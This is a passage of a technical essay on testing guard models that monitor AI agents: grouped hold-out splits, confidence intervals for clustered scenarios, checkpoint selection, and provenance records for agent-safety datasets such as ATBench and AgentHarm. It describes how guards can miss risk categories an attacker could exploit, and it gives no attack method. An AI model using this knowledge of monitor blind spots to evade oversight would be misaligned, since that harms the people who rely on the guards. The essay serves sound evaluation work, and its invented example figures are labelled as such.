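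Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, describe the same rule for biological data and offer software that chooses the groups. The software tries to minimise similarity between the parts while keeping each part near its intended size. They prove that finding the best split is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so the software first clusters the data and then divides the clusters among the parts. Their theory covers any number of properties, but the software handles only two. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, say that with three linked properties, separating all of them "severely reduces usable data".

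Joeres and colleagues warn that such a split underestimates performance when deployment data will resemble the training data, so developers should hold out only the properties they expect to change.

Holding out one property can unintentionally hold out another. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, describe groups of hyenas that each move through different tree cover. Testing a model on a new group may therefore also mean testing it on tree cover absent from its training data. Similarly, if unauthorized payments occur only in the banking suite, developers who hold out banking also hold out that risk. Roberts and colleagues still found grouped splits better than random ones in nearly every case they tested, when the aim was to predict new data. Developers can check for this overlap by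 listing which risks disappear from the training data when each suite is held out.

### Making use of the other 2,350 scenarios

The mixed scenarios can't join the main test, but the same trained guard can be tested on them separately. Each kind of mixture is a partial hold-out:

| New in the test | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Subcategory only | 525 |
| Generator only | 525 |
| Tool suite only | 675 |
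| Subcategory and generator | 175 |
| Subcategory and suite | 225 |
| Generator and suite | 225 |
| All three | 75 |

Research on protein interactions has long reported results this way. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows a scheme by Park and Marcotte that scores protein pairs separately according to whether both, one or neither of the proteins occurred in training. For a guard model, the table shows where performance starts to fall, and filling it in takes only one training run. But the rows use different scenarios, so differences between their scores may be partly due to differences in difficulty.

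Developers can also rotate which groups they hold out. Rotating one property at a time takes 20 + 4 + 10 = 34 training runs and tests every scenario once per property, but each test is new in only one property. Rotating all three together, with four blocks of subcategories, four generators and three blocks of suites, takes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 runs.

A staggered rotation needs only four runs. The first run holds out subcategories 1–5, generator A and suites 1–3, the second holds out subcategories 6–10, generator B and suites 4–6, and so on, with two suites in each of the last two runs. The four tests contain 250 scenarios in total, and every subcategory, generator and suite is held out in exactly one of them. However, each block of subcategories is tested with only one held-out generator, so a low score could be due to either the subcategories or the generator.

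Developers can keep all 4,000 scenarios for training if they generate a new test set with different subcategories, a different generator and different suites. This is usually the best choice if they can afford to pay people to check the new labels. They should spend the budget on many new groups rather than on many scenarios in a few groups.

Ahmadian and colleagues propose another way to keep familiar groups in the test. They choose the test cases so that each drug or protein has about as many positive as negative examples. A model that has learned only that a certain drug usually gives a positive result has no advantage on such a test. Simple baselines that relied on the ratio of positive to negative examples for each drug or protein matched advanced models on ordinary tests, but scored close to chance on the balanced ones.

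For agent data, this would mean equal numbers of safe and unsafe scenarios for each suite, generator and invented user. A lookup table like the one that predicted labels from users in *AgentDrift* would then be useless. This balancing wouldn't remove other shortcuts, such as a hurried tone in the unsafe scenarios, or test performance on unfamiliar groups.

### Explaining a drop in score

Suppose a guard trained on a random 80% of the pool (3,200 scenarios) scores 94% on the rest, and a guard trained for the combined hold-out scores 80% on its 75 test scenarios. The 14-point drop combines the effects of at least three causes: less training data, harder test scenarios and unfamiliar groups.

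Having less data can lower a model's score considerably. Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues measured this effect by applying the field's usual split to only the data that remained after the strictest split. The smaller dataset alone lowered FusionESP's AUC by 1.1 points and ProSmith's by 6.2. Without this control, the whole loss under the strictest split would have looked like an effect of new enzymes and molecules.

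To separate the causes in the agent pool, developers can set aside 75 of the 1,575 training scenarios as a familiar test and train on the other 1,500. They also test the untrained base model, and train a comparison guard on 1,500 scenarios that include the held-out groups, but none of the 75 test scenarios. To keep the variety equal, the comparison guard should also train on 15 subcategories, 3 generators and 7 suites, with the held-out ones among them. In this invented example, the results are:

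| Guard | 75 familiar scenarios | 75 combined hold-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 72% | 64% |
| Trained without the held-out groups | 92% | 80% |
| Trained with the held-out groups | not needed | 89% |

The smaller training set accounts for about 2 of the 14 points, since it lowered accuracy from 94% to 92%. The base model scores 8 points lower on the hold-out than on the familiar test, which suggests that the hold-out scenarios are harder. Training raised accuracy by 20 points on the familiar test and 16 on the hold-out, which leaves only 4 points to attribute to unfamiliarity.

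Comparing gains is better than comparing raw scores, but it can still mislead. The comparison guard gained 25 points on the hold-out and only 20 on the familiar test, because the hold-out left more room to improve. Unfamiliarity therefore lowered the score by 9 points (89% minus 80%), not the 4 points found by comparing gains. If developers can't afford to train a comparison guard, the base model is a reasonable substitute as long as its score isn't close to guessing.

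Comparing a score with that of a base model or a trivial rule also helps readers interpret it. On the strictest enzyme split, FusionESP was right 72.8% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always predicts "no interaction" (73.3%).

### How much 75 scenarios are worth

If a guard misses one case of acting without confirmation, it will probably miss others. Scenarios in the same subcategory therefore carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The effective sample size is

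$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of scenarios, $m$ is the number in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two scenarios in the same group. The 75 test scenarios form 5 subcategories of 15. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth 75 / (1 + 14 × 0.2), or about 20 independent scenarios.

A 95% confidence interval for a pass rate $p$ extends roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}}$ either way. For a pass rate of 80%, the result depends heavily on the correlation:

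| Correlation within a subcategory | Effective number of scenarios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 80% ± 9 points |
| 0.05 | 44 | 80% ± 12 points |
| 0.2 | 20 | 80% ± 18 points |
| 0.5 | 9 | 80% ± 26 points |

Writing more scenarios in the same five subcategories hardly helps. As $m$ grows, the effective size approaches the number of groups divided by $\rho$, which is 5 / 0.2 = 25. Even ten thousand scenarios would leave an interval of about 16 points either way. The staggered rotation does much better, because its 250 scenarios cover all 20 subcategories. They are worth about 74 independent scenarios, which halves the original interval to about 9 points. (This ignores differences between the four guards.)

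A correlation of 0.2 is plausible, judging by other tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for related questions. Allowing for them made the standard errors 3.05 times as large for DROP, where many questions concern the same passage; 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages; and 1.10 times as large for the reading test RACE-H. If the groups of related questions in each test were equal in size, these ratios would imply correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

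Miller's formula doesn't require developers to estimate $\rho$ first. It adds up the products of the deviations for every pair of scenarios in the same group:

$$SE^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(s_{ic}-\bar{s})(s_{jc}-\bar{s}).$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is the score on scenario $i$ in group $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall mean. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products for different scenarios tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the scores within a group are identical, each group counts as one observation. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes standard errors of this kind for language model tests.

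Randomness in an agent's output adds more noise to its test results. Developers can run each scenario several times and average the results before calculating the standard error. In Miller's example, where difficulty is evenly spread, a second run reduces the variance by a third, but more runs can never remove more than two-thirds of it. Extra runs don't reduce the differences between subcategories.

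The interval also accounts only for the kinds of group that vary in the test. The 75 scenarios come from three tool suites and a single generator, so they can't be used to estimate how much the score would change with another generator. Authors should therefore describe the interval as applying to new subcategories written by the same generator used in the test.

### Resampling whole groups

A group bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula for the standard error. Suppose the guard passes 15, 14, 13, 11 and 7 scenarios in the five subcategories, which have 15 scenarios each, for a total of 60 out of 75. A computer draws five subcategories at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the pass rate over all their scenarios. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the pass rates form the 95% confidence interval. An ordinary bootstrap draws individual scenarios instead, so it ignores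 the correlation within subcategories, which is estimated at 0.21 in this example.

Here the group bootstrap gives an interval from about 63% to 95%, which is too narrow. Five groups allow only 126 distinct draws, and none can include a subcategory worse than the worst one observed. The method also underestimates the variance of the mean by a fifth on average. A t-interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five values, gives 80% plus or minus 26 points. Its upper end exceeds 100%, so this approximation doesn't suit the data well either.

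Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested ordinary, clustered and bootstrap confidence intervals on simulated data where the true value was known. With small samples, all three contained the true value less often than they should. Even with 100 independent questions, a nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

For grouped questions, the only method that worked at every sample size was a Bayesian model in which each group has its own pass rate:

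$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the overall pass rate, $\theta_t$ is the rate in group $t$, and $d$ controls how similar the groups are. The correlation within a group is $1/(1+d)$, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to $d = 4$. The calculation covers many values of $\theta$ and $d$ and gives more weight to those that fit the observed results better.

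This Bayesian model is a good choice for five subcategories, but its results depend on its starting assumptions. Bowyer and colleagues assume that $d$ is usually small, which gives correlations below 0.2 a probability of only about 2%. With little data, this can make the interval wider than necessary. Their main simulations also favored the model because they drew the data from the same assumptions. In further tests with different assumptions about the pass rate, its intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones. Developers should repeat the calculation with another plausible assumption about $d$ and report both results.

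Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem and considers bootstrapping mostly unnecessary, which seems to conflict with the advice from Bowyer and colleagues. The difference comes mainly from the number of groups, which determines whose advice applies even if the test has thousands of scenarios. Miller's example with the strongest clustering has 588 passages, while a combined hold-out may have five subcategories.

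#### Comparing two guards

The uncertainty in the difference between two guards' scores is often much smaller when both are tested on the same scenarios. Developers subtract one guard's score from the other's on each scenario, then calculate the clustered standard error of the differences. Miller calls this reduction in uncertainty "free" because it requires no extra data.

Suppose the comparison guard passes 15, 15, 14, 13 and 10 scenarios in the same five subcategories, or 89% overall. If we treat the two guards' results as independent, the 9-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points. Pairing the results by subcategory reduces this to 3.4 points, because both guards do worse on the same subcategories. With only five subcategories, the 95% interval still runs from about 0 to 19 points, so the size of the familiarity gain remains very uncertain.

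#### The worst subcategory

The guard's pass rate averages 80%, but in one subcategory it passes only 7 of 15 scenarios (47%). An attacker who finds that weakness can use it repeatedly, so the average is a poor measure of the harm that could result.

The lowest of several scores will look bad partly by chance. If the guard's true pass rate were 80% in all five subcategories, the worst observed rate would average about 68%. A result as low as 47% would occur only about 2% of the time, so this subcategory is probably harder for the guard. The 95% interval for its true pass rate is wide, from about 25% to 70%. Authors should publish every subcategory's score and number of scenarios beside the mean, and write more scenarios for the weakest one before drawing firm conclusions about it.

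### Choosing a model without using up the test

If developers use scores on the held-out groups to choose among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) or settings, those groups no longer provide an independent test. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, with a true pass rate of 80% on the 75 scenarios. If their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear, on average, almost 9 points better than it is. Real checkpoints share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still inflates the chosen checkpoint's score.

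Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the selection rule matters. They trained nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons, and always tested on a domain left out of training. One dataset, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose color is a misleading clue to the label. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method meant to ignore clues that change between domains:

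| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Validation data from the test domain | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM seemed to beat ordinary training by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST when the researchers chose settings on the test domain, but it had no advantage when they used validation data from the training domains. The apparent gain arose even though they allowed only 20 choices of settings and never picked an earlier checkpoint. They recommend that authors disclose any selection on the test domain and limit access to it.

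The safer approach is to reserve a separate validation group. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) sets aside one environment solely for choosing models, and *OoD-Bench* (2021) uses validation data that resemble neither the training nor the test domain. This assumes, as *OoD-Bench* notes, that a model that does well on one unfamiliar group will do well on another.

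That assumption can fail. In the table above, holding out each training domain in turn led to worse model choices than using ordinary validation data. Most of the 3.2-point difference comes from Colored MNIST, and the average difference on the other six datasets is 0.8 points. A validation group keeps the final test independent, but it doesn't guarantee a better model.

In the running example, reserving 3 subcategories, 1 generator and 2 suites for validation would leave 600 scenarios for training, 30 for validation and 75 for testing, and developers would discard the other 3,295. They would keep more scenarios by reserving 3 of the 15 training subcategories but no generators or suites. This gives 1,260 training and 315 validation scenarios, and the test set doesn't change.

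The mixed scenarios from the combined split aren't suitable for validation, because each contains at least one group reserved for the test. For example, a developer who chose a checkpoint by its score on the 525 scenarios with new subcategories would be selecting partly for performance on those subcategories.

Developers also need to decide which score to maximize. *WOODS* (2022), a set of benchmarks for data that change over time, includes selection by both the average and the worst domain. For a guard, the score on the worst subcategory is often more relevant, but with 15 scenarios per subcategory, selecting by it would mostly reward luck. The cheaper design has 105 scenarios in each validation subcategory, which makes selecting by the worst score more reasonable.

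Testing on several held-out groups gives some further protection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends multiple test domains because it is usually harder to choose settings that happen to suit all of them.

### The cost of retraining

Every hold-out needs a newly trained model, so the number of training runs grows quickly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks for their comparison, partly because they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. Trying 20 settings for each of the 34 single-property hold-outs and repeating everything three times would take 2,040 runs. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* repeated each of its splits ten times with different partitions, which is practical for small models but rarely for large ones.

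Some researchers avoid retraining by scoring an existing model on the part of its test set that is new to it. This is a useful first check, but it can give a different result from retraining. The enzyme model ESP had a published AUC of 0.71 on unfamiliar molecules in its original test set. When Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues retrained it with individual molecules held out, the AUC was 0.565. The two test sets differ, so retraining may not account for the whole drop.

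For agents, supervised fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning in most runs. Szot and colleagues considered reinforcement learning too resource-intensive to repeat for every version of their training data, so they collected one successful trajectory per task from a stronger model and fine-tuned each model on a different selection of these trajectories. Safety developers could similarly collect safe trajectories once and leave out a different group in each run. The gap measured this way might differ from that of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so at least one full run with the final training method is still needed.

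Linear probes need even less compute. Fomin calculated each prompt's activations once, then fitted only a new logistic regression for each of the 17 hold-outs. A guard developer could use probes to look for difficult groups before running full training.

However, probe results depend on technical choices such as where the activations are read. When Fomin read them at the end of the user's message, accuracy was 43% on HarmBench and 71% on LLMail. When he read them just before the model's reply, the order reversed, with 65% on HarmBench and 29% on LLMail. A group that a probe classifies accurately may therefore still be hard for the finished guard.

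Each hold-out score applies only to the model tested in that run. Companies will often want to train the final guard on the whole pool, including the held-out groups. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) compared this kind of retraining with keeping a model from cross-validation, and found that the kept model tended to have a smaller difference between its validation and test scores. Retraining on the whole pool may well produce a better guard, but the hold-out score then describes the training method, and measuring the guard itself on new groups requires a fresh test set.

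## What authors need to disclose about provenance

Readers can interpret a held-out score only if they know what the test scenarios still share with the training data. Authors have this information while their pipeline runs, because the software must track which risk, template and generator it is using, but it is much harder to recover from the finished text. Authors therefore need to save it as they generate the data and publish it as a provenance record, an account of the models, prompts, tools, taxonomy and people behind each scenario and split.

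### A record for the running example

The record needs an identifier for everything that could make two scenarios alike. These are invented entries for the choir scenario in which the agent deletes all four rehearsals:

| Field | Entry | What a missing entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subcategory | Acting without confirmation, both as drawn and after review | Whether a held-out risk stayed in training under another label |
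| Generator and version | Model B, March release, for dialogue and tool outputs; model C for the plan | Whether one model wrote both sets |
| Template | T-031 | Whether the guard already knows the wording |
| Seed | None | Whether both sets contain rewrites of one example |
| Skeleton | K-1188, unsafe version | Whether the safe version is in the training set |
| Tool suite | Calendar and email; 9 tools listed, 2 called | Whether the tools are new to the guard |
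| Filter | Rules 3.1 and model D; passed at the second attempt | Whether one judge removed the borderline cases from both sets |
| Labeler | Set in the plan, confirmed by model D | Whether a guard can score well by repeating the labeler's mistakes |
| Human edits | One reviewer corrected a date | Whether a person ever looked at the scenario |

The record for each tool should include its capability as well as its name, because tools with different names can do the same job. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) start from 42 abstract capabilities and write several concrete tools for each. For searching the web, they have Google, Bing and Baidu tools.

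The skeleton field matters even more in this dataset. Its skeletons are "behavior chains", sequences of one to five capabilities that are used for both harmful and harmless instructions. The dataset has 14,739 generated instructions but only 240 chains, or about 61 instructions per chain. A random split would put almost every chain in both the training and test sets, and a developer needs the chain identifiers to avoid this.

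Authors need to give each model's exact name and version because two products can share a name. At least two guards are called ShieldAgent. One is a pipeline that checks an agent's actions against written safety policies, and the other is a single fine-tuned model from the team behind the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark. Mou and colleagues call the single model ShieldAgent-THU to distinguish it from the pipeline. Li and colleagues cite the pipeline for their ShieldAgent score, but the prompt they print is for one model that returns a verdict and an analysis, so they may have tested the fine-tuned model instead.

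The labeler and human-edit fields show which labels came only from models. For ATBench500, four models voted on every trajectory. *AgentDoG* reports that two experts then reviewed each of the 227 trajectories where the models disagreed, but that people checked only a fifth of the 273 where they agreed, so about 218 of the 500 labels have no human check. GPT-5.2 was one of the four voters, so it agreed with the label on all 273 by definition. A labeler field would let readers score GPT-5.2 on just the trajectories where people decided the label.

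#### The split and the project

The authors also need a record for each split, plus some facts about the project as a whole. This one describes the combined hold-out from the running example, with three of the training subcategories reserved for validation:

| Field | Entry | What a missing entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and code | Test scenarios have a held-out subcategory, generator and suite; script published | Whether anyone can reproduce the split |
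| Groups held out | Subcategories 1–5, generator A, suites 1–3 | In what way the test is new |
| Counts | 1,260 training, 315 validation, 75 test, 2,350 discarded | Whether a smaller training set explains a lower score |
| Tuning | Checkpoint chosen on the validation set; test scored once | Whether the authors picked the model by its test score |
| Taxonomy | Written by the same team, starting from R-Judge's risks | Whether an outside test covers other risks or the same list |
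| Benchmarks consulted | R-Judge and AgentHarm, before generation | Whether the authors fitted their data to a test they also report |
| Team and engine | The same for both sets | Whether the sets share blind spots that no identifier captures |

Tuning includes selecting training data as well as choosing a checkpoint. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes how its developers cut a large pool to about 1,000 training examples. They calculated the direction in which each example would move the model's parameters, and kept the examples whose directions best matched the one that would improve the model's answers to a small set of target prompts. The description doesn't give the source of the target prompts. If they resembled ATBench cases, the selection would favor examples that help on ATBench, even though no test case entered the training set. One line in the record stating where the prompts came from would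 show whether this happened.

Authors also need to list the benchmarks they consulted when designing their data. Zhang and colleagues first compared models on AdvBench's chatbot requests and AgentHarm's agent tasks. Two models that refused nearly 90% or more of the AdvBench requests refused fewer than 20% of the AgentHarm tasks. They then built training data to fix this weakness and measured the result on AgentHarm. This approach is sensible, and they don't report training on any AgentHarm task, but AgentHarm is a less independent test of their method than a benchmark they hadn't studied beforehand.

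#### Reporting overlap on every property

Authors usually report the property they held out and leave out the others. A better summary gives the overlap on each property $k$, which is the share of test scenarios whose group also occurs in training:

$$O_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g_k(i) \in G_k\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of test scenarios, $g_k(i)$ is the group of test scenario $i$, and $G_k$ is the set of groups in the training data. Suppose that each combination of subcategory, generator and suite in the pool has two safe-and-unsafe pairs and one unpaired scenario. The overlaps could then be:

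| Property | Random 20% test set | Combined hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| Subcategory | 100% | 0% |
| Generator | 100% | 0% |
| Tool suite | 100% | 0% |
| Skeleton | 64% | 0% |
| Template | 100% | 95% |
| Planner, filter and labeler | 100% | 100% |

The combined hold-out supports a claim about new risks, generators and tools, but 71 of its 75 test scenarios use a template that also appears in the training set. Without the template row, readers might assume that the wording was new as well. An overlap of 0% means only that no identifier appears in both the training and test sets. Two subcategories can have different names but very similar contents, so authors should add a measure of text similarity, like the nearest-neighbor check for TS-Bench.

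### What existing documentation covers

Several documentation formats can already hold parts of this record. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a list of questions for dataset authors. Croissant, which the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets, with an extension for responsible AI.

Checklists for leakage, where information from the test improperly reaches the model, come from research that uses machine learning to answer scientific questions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. They ask authors to explain in an information sheet why leakage doesn't affect their results. A later checklist, REFORMS, has 32 questions on a wider range of errors.

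Bordes and colleagues (2025) do something similar for evaluations in *Eval Factsheets*. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission released a template for it in July 2025. Many small guard models probably fall outside this requirement.

| Format | What it covers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | The team, collection, labeling, relationships between examples, recommended splits and the reasons for them | Generator versions, templates, tuning, overlap with another dataset |
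| Croissant and its extension | Files, columns, membership of a split, collection method, labeling process and tools | Standard fields for template, seed and skeleton; overlap |
| Leakage checklists | Separation of training and test data, duplicates, dependence between examples, fit between test and claim | Identifiers for each example; shared generators, filters and labelers |
| Eval Factsheets | Who made the test, what it measures, its structure, scoring and reliability | What the test shares with a particular model's training data |
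| EU template | Main data sources, use of synthetic data, the models that generated it | Test sets and individual examples |

The EU template is the most explicit about generators, but it summarizes a complete training set, so readers can't use it to hold one generator out. The leakage checklists come closest to what is needed here because they cover how two datasets relate. The other formats mostly describe one dataset at a time, and two fully documented datasets can still share all their templates.

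Authors can publish a provenance record without a new format by putting the identifiers in ordinary dataset columns, describing those columns with Croissant, and answering the leakage questions for each split. The identifiers are the most important part because readers need them to check the answers, including any claim that training and test data are independent.

### Eight released datasets

The next table applies the record to eight agent safety datasets. One of them, *AgentHarm*, is mostly human-made. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tried using language models to write its tasks, but found the results unrealistic and wrote all the tasks by hand. The table covers only what the papers describe, and the downloadable files may contain further identifiers.

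| Dataset | Who or what wrote it | What links related scenarios | Who or what labeled it | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG training data, over 100,000 trajectories | Model not named in the account of the pipeline | Risk combination and plan | The plan, checked by rules and a model | Generator |
| ATBench, 1,000 trajectories | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Skeleton for safe and unsafe versions | The plan, then five people from the team | Overlap with the tools used to train the guards it tests |
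| TS-Bench, 9,381 steps | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an inherited model | Source dataset, domain and trajectory | Rules for each source; labeler not named | Generator of the reused part |
| AgentAlign, 18,749 examples | Instruction writer not named; Mistral-Large and Claude 3.5 Haiku for responses | 240 behavior chains | The prompt, checked by a model | Instruction writer |
| AgentHarm, 440 tasks | People, with some long tool outputs by models | Four versions of each behavior | Written rubrics, with a model for narrow checks | Why the public set is smaller than described |
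| Pre-Exec Bench, 1,672 plans | Eight open models | Harmless plan before the risk was added | The pipeline, approved by three experts | Scores by generator |
| HINTBench, 596 trajectories | Model not named in the account of the pipeline | 30 environment seeds; safe originals of risky trajectories | Three people, with unanimous approval for the synthetic part | Which benchmarks some seeds came from |
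| AgentDoG 1.5 training data, about 1,000 examples | Model not named in the account of the pipeline; GPT-5.4 for rationales | Skeleton for safe and unsafe versions | The plan, checked by rules and a model | Source of the target prompts; tool overlap with ATBench |

The papers usually give useful detail about labels but much less about generators. The descriptions of four of the eight datasets don't name the model that wrote the main text, so nobody outside those teams can check a claim that a test set from, say, GPT-5.5 is new to the guard.

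Information about the 30 seeds of *HINTBench* also exists but needs an identifier. Some seeds are adapted from earlier agent benchmarks, and others generalize patterns found in audits of office agents at the company that made the benchmark. The 536 synthetic trajectories average about 18 per seed. If a seed came from AgentDojo, a guard's training on AgentDojo logs might already have covered its tools and tasks.

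#### A generator inherited from another dataset

A dataset's description can also omit a model that generated some of its text. For TS-Bench, Mou and colleagues used GPT-4o to run the agent on AgentAlign's harmful instructions, because AgentAlign contains only refusals for them. They reused AgentAlign's existing trajectories for the harmless instructions but don't name the model that generated them. Zhang and colleagues identify it as Mistral-Large.

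In this part of the training set, then, one model handled the harmful requests and another the harmless ones. TS-Guard is trained partly to judge whether a request is harmful, and it could learn to do so by recognizing the agent's writing style. The effect may well be small, because this part has less than a third of the training steps and many harmful requests are obvious from their wording. The shortcut also wouldn't help on the AgentHarm test, where the same three models handled both kinds of request. But readers would have to compare two papers to discover this possible problem, which a generator column would make obvious.

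Such a column would also allow a useful test with almost no extra work. GPT-4o ran the agent for all the new training trajectories, but Qwen3-30B-A3B also ran it for parts of the AgentHarm and AgentDojo tests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for part of AgentHarm. Separate scores for these two models' trajectories would show how well TS-Guard handles agents it didn't train on.

#### Different counts for the same dataset

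*AgentDoG* gives three tool counts in connection with ATBench500: 2,157 in its list of contributions, 1,575 in its description of the benchmark, and 2,292 in its account of the separate test library. Li and colleagues later report 1,575 available tools, of which the agents used 1,357.

Most of these numbers fit together if the library had 2,292 tools, the trajectories offered 1,575 of them to the agent, and the agent called 1,357. The 2,157 figure doesn't clearly fit. It doesn't seem to come from a different set of trajectories, because the 4,486 turns in the same sentence match the average of 8.97 turns for 500 trajectories. A team that wants to keep ATBench500's tools out of its own training data needs the actual list of tools, and should exclude every tool in the library to be safe.

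Counting rules can change a paper's claims. *AgentDoG* describes its training library as more than 40 times larger than those of existing benchmarks, but it is only about 11 times larger than ASSE-Safety's by Li and colleagues' higher count.

Papers also report different numbers for AgentHarm. Andriushchenko et al. describe 110 harmful behaviors in four versions each, split into 44 validation tasks, 264 public test tasks and 132 private test tasks. But Zhang et al. and Mou et al. each count 176 harmful tasks in the version they used. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), an audit of tests for agents' tool calls, traces the 176 tasks to 44 scenarios in 8 harm categories, whereas the original paper lists 11 categories.

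The public test set therefore lacks 22 behaviors. If the release left out three categories with six behaviors each, that would account for 18 of them. Zhang and colleagues still describe their 176 tasks as covering all 11 categories. A good AgentHarm score may not cover some of the harms in the original paper, and readers need the list of released categories to know which ones.

#### Names with two meanings

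A dataset's name can be as ambiguous as a model's. *HINTBench* compares its trajectories with those of "ATBench", but the average length it gives for ATBench, 8.972, is that of the 500-case version. Which version is meant hardly matters for a comparison of length, but it would matter a great deal for a guard's accuracy, which can differ by almost 30 points between the two versions.

The confusion around Pre-Exec Bench, the test set from Huang and colleagues, is more serious. *DRAFT* (2026), a paper on a method for judging agent safety, correctly describes AuraGen as the engine Huang and colleagues built to generate training data. Hong and colleagues use almost the same sentences to describe Pre-Exec Bench. If they used the benchmark, as the name suggests, their guard trained on expert-approved plans from eight models. If they used AuraGen's output, it may have trained on unchecked plans from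 a single model. A version number and a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would show which dataset they used.

The word "environment" can have two meanings in one paper. *Who Tests the Testers?* sorts the AgentHarm scenarios into five environments by harm category, but sorts another dataset by the domain of its tools, such as video or shopping. Holding out an environment would test new risks in the first dataset and new tools in the second. Authors should therefore disclose the rule for forming groups as well as the group names.

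### Reasons to withhold data

Authors sometimes have good reasons not to release everything, but most of these reasons apply to the scenario text and not to the scenario identifiers.

A pool of realistic attacks could help attackers. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced this risk in AgentHarm, which they released publicly, by using tools that only imitate real services and have no effect outside the test, and by keeping real people's names and addresses out of the tasks. Where authors can't make the content safe, they can withhold the prompts and trajectories and still publish how scenarios are related. For example, an attacker can't use the fact that scenario 2,017 shares template T-031 with 19 others.

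Developers may train on a public test set, deliberately or by accident. Disclosing the names of held-out groups can add to this contamination, because once authors announce that they hold out "approval bypass", another team can generate thousands of training scenarios about it. Authors can delay this by withholding the names until they publish the results, but they can't keep a test new forever. A dated list of held-out groups at least lets readers see which later models could have been trained on scenarios from those groups.

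**Commercial prompts.** *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defense for agents in commercial use, comes with its benchmark, labels and splits, but its developers keep the exact production prompt secret for security and business reasons. That prompt instructs the guard and isn't described as a source of the test cases, so readers can still examine the split, but they can't tell whether the prompt contains rules that fit the benchmark especially well. The configuration labeled "iterated" correctly blocked 949 turns, up from 897 for the previous one. If the developers revised the prompt after seeing errors on the same turns, part of the gain may not carry over to new ones. They can disclose which turns they used to revise the prompt without revealing the prompt itself.

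The developers also used generative AI to write benchmark examples and prompt templates, but they don't name the tools in their statement about this use. This makes the test's independence harder to judge, and model names are rarely trade secrets. *SingGuard-NSFA*, by contrast, lists all 74 of its generators by family.

Wang and colleagues drew 60 of HINTBench's cases from audits of real office agents, whose logs contain private and business information. They rebuilt the cases, removed or rewrote identifying details, and released no original messages, tool outputs or logs. This is a reasonable compromise, but rewriting can introduce a style that the original logs didn't have. The provenance record should mark such cases as reconstructed and name any model that helped rewrite them.

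### Disclosure without full release

Authors can combine several partial measures, depending on what they need to protect.

#### Codes and hashes

Arbitrary codes such as T-031 are enough to show which scenarios in one dataset belong together. They reveal nothing about the template, and readers can use them to rebuild a split, look for leaks and calculate clustered standard errors. If authors also publish the guard's verdict on each scenario, readers can calculate separate scores for any group. For a pool of 4,000 scenarios, this takes one small table, which is less work than any other useful step.

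Hashes let teams compare the tools in their datasets, because the same text produces the same hash everywhere. Arbitrary codes don't allow this, since each team would invent its own. If *AgentDoG 1.5* included a hash for each of its 5,973 tools and MCP servers, and Li and colleagues published hashes for ATBench's 2,084 tools, anyone could count the exact matches. The teams would first have to standardize the definitions so that small formatting differences don't hide a match. Anyone can also hash a list of known tool names to find out which ones a dataset contains. This is harmless for public tools, but a team with secret internal tools may object.

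A method called MinHash can detect partial overlap without the full text. Each scenario gets a signature of, say, 128 numbers. To calculate each number, a different hash function is applied to every short word sequence in the scenario, and the smallest result is kept. Two scenarios agree on any one number with a probability equal to their text overlap $J$, so the share of matching numbers is an estimate of $J$ with standard error

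$$\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{128}}.$$

For an overlap of 0.6, the error is about 0.04, which is small enough to find scenarios filled in from one template. However, MinHash misses paraphrases. Someone who guesses a phrase can also test whether it probably occurs in the data, so MinHash is better suited to commercial data than to dangerous material.

#### Private test portions

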